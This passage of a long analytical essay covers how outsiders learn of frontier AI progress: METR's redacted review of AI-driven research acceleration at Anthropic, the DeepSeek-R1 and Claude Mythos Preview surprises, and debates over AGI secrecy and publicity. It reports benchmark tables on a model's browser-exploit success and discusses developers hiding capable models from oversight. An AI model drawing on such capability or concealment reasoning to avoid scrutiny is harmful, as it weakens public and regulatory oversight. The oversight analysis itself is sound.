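But outsiders couldn't tell from the proof how fast AI was advancing. Anthropic had also called the August model an unreleased research version of Claude, so the model behind the proof might have been the same system or a much better one. If it was the same, the ability to prove the hypothesis may have existed in August and needed only more computing time or better questions. If it wasn't, the company's models had improved enormously in three months. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether the model was good at running experiments or managing people, which AGI would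 require too.

OpenAI gave a similar signal in September. Willison (2026) noted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that the company had used an unreleased model to resolve the problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The news was partly overshadowed by a complaint from Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician who was working on related problems with a colleague at Anthropic. The two had rushed to publish their own results. Competition for credit brings results out sooner than a cautious company might like, which helps outside observers.

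A company that wanted to hide a model would not publish the model's results. GCHQ kept first-rate mathematical results from the 1970s secret for over twenty years. So although outsiders can learn a lot from a hidden model's proofs if they are published, a lack of published proofs isn't a sign that no such model exists.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Giving independent evaluators access is a more systematic way to find out what capabilities a company has. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help malicious people and some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would instead see the evidence and report their conclusions.

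The team's first assignment was to find out whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half people full time. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models. METR couldn't freely explore the company's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

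METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was that scores on an index combining many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Bot Mutiny reports that including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4, and that METR offered two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. Or other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

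METR was confident that growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year, according to Lorica.

If these estimates are right, three months of secrecy at Anthropic now hides about as much progress as six months did before. This change was hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, when the first Mythos model appeared, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The unreleased models make that argument very hard to sustain. dprkay replotted the data and preferred to read it as a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Outsiders might have time to catch up after a single jump, but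 they would keep falling behind if the acceleration lasted.

People who study this professionally were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one, by Mowshowitz's account. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, wrote that AI was already better at AI research, by a wide margin, than he had realised, and was also improving faster. He now expects AI to take over that research sooner, but still thinks a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow progress later. Mowshowitz wasn't surprised, and asks why anyone was, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same publicly for months.

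### What METR couldn't print

Readers can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Its stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

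Anthropic's reason for the redactions is the familiar worry about races, which is fair because a detailed account of which methods had sped up research would be very useful to a rival. But as Mowshowitz observes, the redactions covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which will largely determine whether progress keeps accelerating. The public has to take METR's word on the point that matters most for how much time is left. The missing pages might not settle that point, though. METR cautions that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure what to make of it.

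The public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report give a clearer example of what outsiders miss. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

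Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI helped much, and AI's contribution could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted assessment, wrote on 6 November that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. Earlier that week, the company had said in a securities filing only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold,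 based on what it expected from future models.

METR published that review on 5 November, 113 days after the date of the models it covered. Outsiders learned of Claude Mythos Preview in 42 days, but waited nearly four months for an independent opinion on whether AI was doubling the speed of Anthropic's research. Time horizons currently double in less time than that. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would leave time for few four-month reviews.

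An earlier METR review relied partly on the model being public. In May 2026, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR still accepted the conclusion, partly because the model had been on sale for some time and nobody had reported it automating a whole field of research. Evaluators would not have that evidence for a model kept inside the company.

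## Two recent surprises: DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Mythos Preview

Twice since the start of 2025, a new AI model has alarmed investors or governments almost overnight. DeepSeek-R1 did so in January 2025, a week after its Chinese developer released it for anyone to download. Claude Mythos Preview did so in April 2026, when Anthropic's staff had already been using it for six weeks. Neither model was AGI. Outsiders overlooked evidence about DeepSeek-R1 that they could have read, but they had almost nothing to read about Mythos Preview until Anthropic chose to disclose information about it.

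### What DeepSeek had already published

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund. In the two months before the alarm, it released the following:

- On 20 November 2024, a preview of a reasoning model, which writes out its working before it answers. Anyone could try it on DeepSeek's website, and the company reported that it roughly matched OpenAI's o1-preview on competition mathematics.
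- On 26 December, DeepSeek-V3, a general model with a detailed technical report. DeepSeek put the final training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at a rent of $2 an hour.
- Around 10 January 2025, a free phone app.
- On 20 January, DeepSeek-R1 itself, a reasoning model built on V3, with a paper explaining how the company had trained it. R1 scored 79.8% on a well-known American mathematics exam, against 79.2% for OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek charged about $2 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that R1 wrote, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1.

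American stock markets were closed for a holiday on 20 January but open for the next four days, and shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, ended the week higher. On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. Its market value dropped by about $590 billion, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. The Nasdaq index fell about 3%. Investors feared that if companies could train good models so cheaply, they would buy fewer chips.

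President Trump called DeepSeek "a wake-up call" for American industry the same day. Italy's data protection authority moved to block the app on 30 January over privacy, and Australia banned it from government devices on 4 February over security, so neither decision dealt with how capable the model was.

Hardly anything about the model was new on 27 January. The app had just overtaken ChatGPT at the top of Apple's American download chart, and the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment" the day before. The $5.6 million figure that seems to have frightened people most was a month old. It was for V3, not R1, and DeepSeek had stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that week that V3 was the real innovation and should have caught people's attention in December. He also thought its cost was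 roughly in line with the rate at which training was getting cheaper. Amodei runs a rival company and was arguing for tighter limits on chip exports to China, but the dates can be checked independently.

Widespread attention can itself give investors new information, though. An investor who read and understood the R1 paper on 20 January would still have had to guess when others would react. Once the app topped the chart, investors knew that others had heard of it too. It is also unclear whether the sellers were right. Nvidia's shares regained nearly 9% the next day and had passed their January peak by late June, so some investors who ignored DeepSeek's papers and held their shares may have done better than those who sold.

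So the fall in Nvidia's shares is good evidence that people can overlook a technical report for a month, but we can't infer much from it about how DeepSeek would affect chip sales.

### How Mythos Preview became public

Anthropic had some warning, because Claude Mythos Preview showed signs of being unusually capable early in training. Tests then showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without help. This ability came from general improvements in coding and reasoning, which Anthropic's rivals were also pursuing. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic hadn't given the model any specialised cyber training.

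| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since staff began using it |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Staff start using an early version | 0 |
| Late March | A draft blog post leaks | About 30 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model, and US officials meet bank chiefs | 42 |
| 10 April | The Bank of Canada meets Canadian banks | 45 |
| 15 April | The Bank of England's governor names Mythos in a speech | 50 |
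| 2 June | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations | 98 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a successor, with a version for the public | 105 |

The leak came from a mistake in how Anthropic had set up its website software. The draft called the model "a step change" and warned that models like it would soon outpace defenders. The earlier leak calculation left out accidents like this one.

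Many people outside Anthropic already knew by then, or learned soon afterwards. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that the company used the model internally before giving it to a small set of customers. METR, Epoch AI and some government organisations tested it before launch. Anthropic told Platformer that it had also briefed senior US officials, including some at the agency that defends civilian computer networks and the government centre that tests AI models.

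Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, that it would not make the model generally available. Twelve organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and Anthropic itself, and more than 40 others would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Many of these partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

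### The official response

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury to make sure the banks knew what Mythos and similar models might do and were protecting their systems. Accounts differ on the date, but Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) gives it as Tuesday 7 April. They summoned the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, among others. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, the only bank among the named launch partners, couldn't attend.

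They were able to meet so quickly partly because many of the executives happened to be in Washington already for an industry gathering. Anthropic's relations with the government didn't help, since the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and Anthropic was fighting the label in court.

Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to delay a public release "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic's documents describe the restriction as the company's decision. Both accounts may be partly true, since the two sides had been talking. But it is unclear from either whether the government could have stopped Anthropic from releasing the model publicly in April.

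The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks and financial firms on 10 April. In Britain, The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days* reported that the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Treasury and the National Cyber Security Centre would brief banks, insurers and exchanges within a fortnight. The group due to meet includes the heads of Britain's eight largest banks. Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said on 15 April that cyber risk had risen faster in regulators' rankings than any other category in recent years. Anthropic planned to give British financial institutions access to Mythos the following week.

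Officials who had heard of the model didn't necessarily know what to do about it. When finance ministers and central bankers were in Washington that month for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, they had "far more questions than answers" about Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026).

### Who could use it later

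On 16 April Anthropic released a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to everyone. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) noted that the company's chart showed how far it trailed Mythos Preview. For once, outsiders could see the gap between the best model they could buy and the best one that existed.

The restrictions on Mythos-level models then changed quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it released Claude Mythos 5, a slightly better model, to selected cyber defenders, and Fable 5, a version that blocked dangerous requests, to the public. Anyone who had expected months to prepare after reading the June statement would have had only a week.

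The US government then used its powers over exports to order Anthropic to suspend all access to both models. After officials gave approval on 26 June, the company restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*). Fable 5 was available worldwide again by 1 July, two weeks after the order, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). In October, Anthropic replaced the original arrangement with three levels of access for security professionals.

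Government agencies received briefings on Mythos Preview before it launched, but two months later the government stopped a release when the model was already out. The early notice evidently hadn't led to an agreed plan for the next model.

### How big the jump was

On Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, had kept close to a line rising by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, so it was ahead of schedule by

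5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years, or about five months

That is far below the ten-year minimum in AI Impacts' study of jumps, but it still brought bank chiefs to the Treasury.

To test whether progress had sped up, Anthropic also fitted one line to the scores of its older models and another to those of its newer ones. The second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on where the company put the break. The highest figure comes from starting the second line at Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so it depends heavily on which day Anthropic chose for the announcement. Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for the model and a different reasonable selection could have raised or lowered its score.

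Opus 4.7, released nine days after the Mythos announcement, gave another reason for doubt because it was only 1.0 point above the old line. Mowshowitz concluded in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Mythos Preview had done better because it was larger. A company can get such a jump by training a bigger model, but it would need an even bigger one to get another. However, Opus 4.7 is a weak test of whether Mythos was speeding up Anthropic's research, because staff had had only about seven weeks to use Mythos in building it.

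Mythos 5 was a better test. It scored 161.3 on a revised version of the index, against 158.9 for Mythos Preview. That was a gain of 2.4 points in nine weeks, close to the 2.3 expected from the old trend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had raised the trend line once without making it steeper. But each score had a margin of error of several points, so the two scores couldn't rule out a doubling in the speed of progress, which would have meant an expected gain of 4.7 points. METR later estimated that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025, which suggests that the June conclusion was too reassuring.

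Anthropic attributed the jump to human researchers, who said in interviews with the company that earlier AI models had not helped them significantly. Anthropic kept the details secret. Staff thought Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. The company estimated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since experiments also need computing power.

### Cyber skills

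The jump was larger in hacking, and this was what worried governments. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equally good, partly because they had seen tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5.

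An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. In its report on Claude Opus 4.8, the public model that followed Opus 4.7, Anthropic compared the three models with their safeguards off:

| Test | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known flaws from a description | 73.1% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| Steps towards a full browser exploit, out of 16 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 9.9 |
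| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 1.2% | 8.8% | 70.8% |

The models look similar on the first test, which may be close to its ceiling. On the last test, Mythos Preview succeeded about eight times as often as a public model released weeks later. This fits Grace's finding that jumps are more common in particular features of a product. Someone following only the general index would have seen a model arrive five months early and might have missed the change in what it could do to a browser.

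Sceptics had stronger grounds for doubting that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. The security company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked program that moves data across the internet. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos was better than earlier tools. The security expert Bruce Schneier called the episode "very much a PR play", though he accepted that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack.

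The record of reported flaws doesn't resolve the dispute. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported across 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the advance in writing exploits was clearly large, but that the main gains in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and a better sense of which flaws mattered.

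### Whether early notice helped

The partners' head start did some good. By the time Anthropic described the flaws in OpenBSD, the video software and Linux, their makers had fixed them. By early June, partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, thought defenders had only about six months before freely downloadable models caught up at finding bugs. If he was right, a few extra weeks was a meaningful share of that time.

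It is much harder to tell how many attacks this prevented. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck, so many of the 10,000 were probably still unfixed in June. If a list of unfixed flaws leaks, those flaws can be more dangerous than ones nobody has found. We also can't observe what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. GPT-5.5's launch didn't lead to a catastrophe, but GPT-5.5 was much worse at writing exploits than Mythos Preview.

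Some organisations also got less notice than others. The first group of partners included few organisations in power, water or healthcare, and most of those that later joined from these industries waited another eight weeks. These organisations had less money for security than Apple or Google and arguably needed the time more. Anthropic chose who went first and had sensible reasons for starting with companies whose software everyone else uses, but organisations left out, such as hospitals, could not appeal the decision.

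This is a better argument for early notice than for secrecy. The partners benefited because Anthropic told them before it told the public, and they could fix their software without learning how the company had trained the model. They would have started several weeks later if Anthropic had told no one before 7 April, and attackers could have used the exploits if it had published them with the announcement.

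### How the two surprises compare

Institutions reacted much faster to Mythos Preview than to DeepSeek, measured from when the information became available to them. Investors took 32 days to react to V3's technical report and a week to react to R1. American officials met the banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, and Canadian officials did so three days later. The developers' behaviour probably explains much of the difference. DeepSeek published papers and left people to work out the implications, while Anthropic warned officials of a specific danger and gave them examples.

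It also helped that the danger was familiar. Banks already had security teams and regulators who worried about hackers, and software companies already knew how to issue a fix. Even so, the bank chiefs' meeting came six weeks after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos. Anthropic may have been legally required to report the model to someone during that time, but it chose when to announce the model publicly.

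Both developers eventually wanted attention. DeepSeek wanted users, and Anthropic wanted partners and perhaps, as Schneier suspected, publicity. An AGI developer with the motives Kokotajlo describes would want as little attention as possible, so the speed of the response in April 2026 is little evidence of how well governments would respond to a company that was hiding. At most, it suggests how fast they can move when a company helps them and the bank chiefs are already in town.

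The mistakes were also recoverable. Nvidia's shares rose again, and programmers can patch browser flaws. Two cases can't show how often AI will surprise people, but they do show that a developer can publish something without anyone important noticing, and that a company's best model may be one it doesn't sell.

The American, Canadian and British meetings in April were about cyberattacks, the part of the news that officials had institutions to handle. On the day of the announcement, Anthropic also reported that, in a test, Mythos Preview had rediscovered four of the five key ideas in an unpublished machine-learning project, while its predecessor had found two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need between several days and a week to come up with those four ideas and make them work. This result is more relevant to AGI than a browser flaw is, but few officials were responsible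 for responding to it.

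## What happened when people who expected AGI early said so

In July 2011, Friendly-HI suggested that people who expected AGI should eventually tell the public less, fearing that speaking openly would turn the public against them. Some of them had already been talking about AGI openly for a decade. For years the public hardly noticed, but a few of those who listened later founded or funded DeepMind and OpenAI.

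If the early talk created those companies, it greatly harmed the informed group by giving it competitors, an example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The harm was much smaller if the founders would have acted anyway.

### DeepMind and its first investor

Shane Legg was a software engineer when he read Ray Kurzweil's optimistic book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He came away thinking there was a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2028, and according to a TIME profile he took this seriously enough to return to university and start a PhD on AI in 2003. In 2009 he met Demis Hassabis at University College London, and the next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman.

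Public talk about AGI did change one founder's career. But Kurzweil was promoting a hopeful vision to a mass audience, and he would have continued even if everyone who worried about AGI had kept quiet.

Legg also knew what the worriers thought, and he evidently took their subject seriously but rejected the Singularity Institute's plan. *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes a post he wrote before DeepMind existed, in which he described the institute as trusting only a single, centrally coordinated project that aimed for a provably correct system. He thought that relying on one such project "spells almost certain failure". He wanted a parent organisation that would back several teams, drop the ones that made no progress, and work on safety in the background until one of them got close. On Halloween 2009 he gave a talk called "Machine Super Intelligence" to 50 people in London, and Wood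 (2009) wrote it up two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*.

DeepMind's founders also needed money. In August 2010 Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the institute's conference in San Francisco. JPT's *DeepMind and Google* describes him stalling on stage before he could bring himself to say that his subject was building "AGI". Peter Thiel, an investor who had given money to the institute, held a party at his house. There, Hassabis talked to Thiel about why a bishop and a knight are worth the same in chess but have different strengths. Thiel met the founders the next day and later invested about $2.25 million, according to Business Insider. Alton's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce them to their first funder.

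Even without the institute, Hassabis would probably have found a way to reach Thiel, since DeepMind's founders had already decided to build AGI and he said he had prepared for their meeting for a year. It is harder to say whether anyone would have funded DeepMind. Thiel invested partly because the idea was so unfashionable, according to *Book review*, which discusses Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream.

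That suggests the institute's circle mattered mostly in 2010. Two or three years later, after neural networks had started winning image-recognition contests, DeepMind could have found money elsewhere, and in 2014 Google bought it. The early advocates probably helped DeepMind start a couple of years sooner. That can be enough to decide who leads a young field, but it is a smaller effect than creating a company that would otherwise never have existed.

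### Musk, Altman and the fear of Google

On 3 August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* pointed out at the time that Musk had already invested in Vicarious, a company that wanted to build human-level vision and language, so the book can't have started his interest in AI.

Musk gives a different origin for OpenAI. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* that Musk testified Larry Page of Google called him a "specieist" in 2015 for favouring humans over future digital life. Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because of that insult. He was suing OpenAI for betraying its mission, so it helped his case to say he had founded it to protect humanity from Google.

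The founders' emails, published in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, support him on the main point and predate the quarrel. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Musk that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost definitely impossible, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". By February 2016 Musk was writing that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years.

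Google owned DeepMind by then. The early advocates had helped DeepMind get its first investment, and DeepMind had since become a reason to start another company. This is the best evidence that the advocates' publicity backfired.

Altman had also read the warnings. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a 2015 blog post from before OpenAI, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and said Bostrom's book was the best thing he had seen on the topic. He also believed that nobody could prevent AI, and the two beliefs together made a case for building it first. A reader of the same book who thought governments could halt AI would have drawn the opposite conclusion.

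In February 2023 Altman tweeted that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded, and being "critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot (2023), a newsletter, interpreted the tweet as a riposte, because Yudkowsky had recently been blaming Altman and his peers for bringing on humanity's doom. It was convenient for Altman to share the responsibility with a fierce critic, but he was in a position to know what had influenced his own decision. He told an interviewer that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was" in 2014, Fortune (2025) reported, so the few people who discussed it seriously then could have had an unusual influence on who joined them.

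The emails also contain evidence on the other side. In February 2016, OpenAI's Greg Brockman wrote that Facebook's AI lab had verbally offered one researcher about $1.25 million a year, Google was paying another $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in stock, and Apple was offering people $550,000. These companies had ordinary commercial reasons to want AI and would have kept hiring even if no one had ever mentioned superintelligence. Google researchers also published the transformer, the design on which OpenAI built its GPT models, in 2017.

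Even without the early warnings, large AI labs would almost certainly exist today, though OpenAI might not be one of them. Another company might have released the first famous chatbot a few years later than OpenAI did.

### Speaking first and going quiet later

OpenAI's founders treated publicity as an asset. Musk wanted the launch announcement to appeal to ordinary people, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us". He also wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, since $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending.

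OpenAI's founders expected to need publicity only for a while. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk an essay arguing that it was dangerous to give AI research away. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes", but that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that everyone should benefit from the finished AI but that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk agreed.

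This is close to Friendly-HI's schedule, in which the group talks freely while it needs recruits and says less once AGI becomes credible. OpenAI was fairly candid about the plan, writing in its 2018 charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its traditional publishing. Its public announcements brought it recruits, and it could still protect its methods. So a group can be open about its goal without giving up a technical lead, which weakens the claim that talking early destroys the advantage.

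### The comparison nobody can make

We can't observe what would have happened if Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Legg had kept quiet, and the founders' memories are weak evidence. Someone who remembers being inspired by a book can't know what they would have read instead, and Musk and Altman both had reasons to prefer certain versions of the story. We also hear mostly from people who built something. Many more read the same essays and built nothing, and a few may have decided not to work on AI at all, but there is little record of their decisions.

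The missing comparison would also have to cover who built AI and how carefully they built it. Legg led DeepMind's AGI safety team and made a point of telling job applicants how soon AGI might come and how dangerous it could be. If the early advocates had stayed silent, the people running today's labs might never have heard their arguments.

Suppose each extra year of preparation would cut the chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and early talk of AGI brought it forward by three years. That talk was worthwhile if it made the leading developers careful enough to cut the chance by more than three points. Nobody has measured any of these numbers, and anyone who thinks the labs' safety work is mostly for show will estimate the benefit at close to zero.

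### MIRI goes private, then public

The Singularity Institute, which later renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tried both secrecy and publicity. In November 2018, MIRI's *2018 Update* announced a policy of "nondisclosed-by-default" research. Its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that most results would stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because the release would help safety. MIRI worried that a better theory of how minds work could also help people build dangerous ones. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without first asking whether each idea was safe to publish.

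The policy restricted research results, but MIRI kept saying that AI was dangerous. The policy was therefore more like the 1940 decision to withhold the carbon measurement than the silence Friendly-HI had in mind.

Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought MIRI's experiment in keeping its research private was useful, if only because it would produce data about the consequences. It has produced very little data. At the end of 2020, MIRI said this research had not gone as well as it hoped. Perhaps the problem was simply too hard, or perhaps outside critics would have spotted a wrong turn sooner. People who never saw the work can't tell which is true, or whether publishing it would have helped a careless developer.

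By April 2022 Yudkowsky put humanity's chance of survival at about zero. He no longer believed anyone would make AI safe in time, so he decided to tell people not to build it. He went on a cryptocurrency podcast in February 2023 expecting to be ignored, but "people listened instead", he told TIME (2023). He then gave a TED talk, appeared on a congressman's podcast and wrote an article calling for a total halt, with international agreements that would allow governments to bomb rogue data centres. A reporter raised the article at a White House press briefing.

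MIRI followed him in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) named "broad public communication and policy change" as its new top priority. It gave two main reasons:

- It had become more pessimistic that researchers would learn to control AI in time.
- It had become somewhat more hopeful that governments might agree to stop frontier AI development for a very long time.

ChatGPT contributed a lot to MIRI's second change of strategy. MIRI observed that after its release, many groups that would once have dismissed the risk of extinction began to discuss it. *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024) stated the new objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. By December, MIRI (2024) was describing an extinction-level catastrophe as extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the research.

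MIRI did nearly the reverse of what Friendly-HI had advised. It kept its research private while few people cared, then campaigned loudly once many did. Friendly-HI wanted to protect a group that would build a friendly AGI. But by 2024 MIRI had no lead to protect and wanted everyone building AGI to stop, which it could achieve only by persuading governments in public.

### Keeping strategy private

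In 2019, while MIRI was keeping its research private, Jessica Taylor, a former employee, criticized a broader kind of secrecy in *The AI Timelines Scam*. She described people arguing in conversation that others would soon build AGI, so "we" had to build it first to make it safe, and had to discuss strategy in private so that others didn't get the wrong ideas. Taylor thought these claims rested on "scary stories, not historically validated threat models". Nobody else could check the claims if the people making them also kept their reasons private.

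In the discussion that followed, she accepted that some technical details should stay secret but argued that strategy shouldn't. She said that a group that wants outsiders to have better beliefs about AI strategy should talk to them, since the good conversations will outweigh the bad ones. If the group wants them to have worse beliefs, they have reason to suspect that it isn't acting in their interest. She meant talking to people who would be interested in the ideas, not running an advertising campaign. She also accepted that it might become right to stop discussing some topics, if someone could make a good public argument for doing so.

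A MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that discussing strategy often reveals technical ideas. If someone expects AGI soon because two existing methods would work well together, explaining the forecast could prompt a stranger to combine them. People can also learn from what an explanation leaves out. For example, American officials defended the Space Shuttle with savings that didn't add up, so the Soviets guessed that it had a secret use and built a copy.

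This objection is a good reason to withhold some of the reasoning, but it gives little reason to withhold the conclusion. As another commenter suggested, forecasters can give their probabilities and say what share of their reasoning they are withholding. Taylor also suggested showing the secret to someone both sides trust, who then tells everyone else how dangerous it is. With either approach, the public learns that AGI may be near without learning how to build it. METR later did something like what Taylor suggested at Anthropic.

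A post on AI governance written soon after ChatGPT's release took a more cautious view. It gave a 60% chance that avoiding publicity about AGI risk would be more promising if AGI arrived before 2030 than if it arrived later. This estimate compares the two scenarios and is not the probability that avoiding publicity would be right in either.

The reasoning was a version of Bostrom's attention hazard. A government that grasped AGI's power but ignored the danger might enter the race. Keeping governments out for a few years could matter if AGI was coming soon, though they would find out anyway if it was further off. In the comments, one of the post's authors pointed out that the largest training runs probably cost no more than $200 million, while even a country like France could put $50 billion into AGI and bring it forward by years. He also expected officials who heard about the risk to conclude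 that China would build a bad AGI, so their own country should build a good one first.

A novelist who was about to publish a book on the subject objected that anyone able to build AGI was already trying to. That was an overstatement in 2022, when many officials had barely heard of large language models. But the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China that October, the month before ChatGPT came out, so at least some officials saw AI as a contest before the warnings became popular.

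The post also said that its advice would lapse once governments were already discussing AGI, at which point talking about the risk of accidents would probably be a good strategy. Governments have clearly been discussing AGI for some time, so a person who agreed with the post in 2022 should now favour speaking.

### Aschenbrenner's essay and his fund

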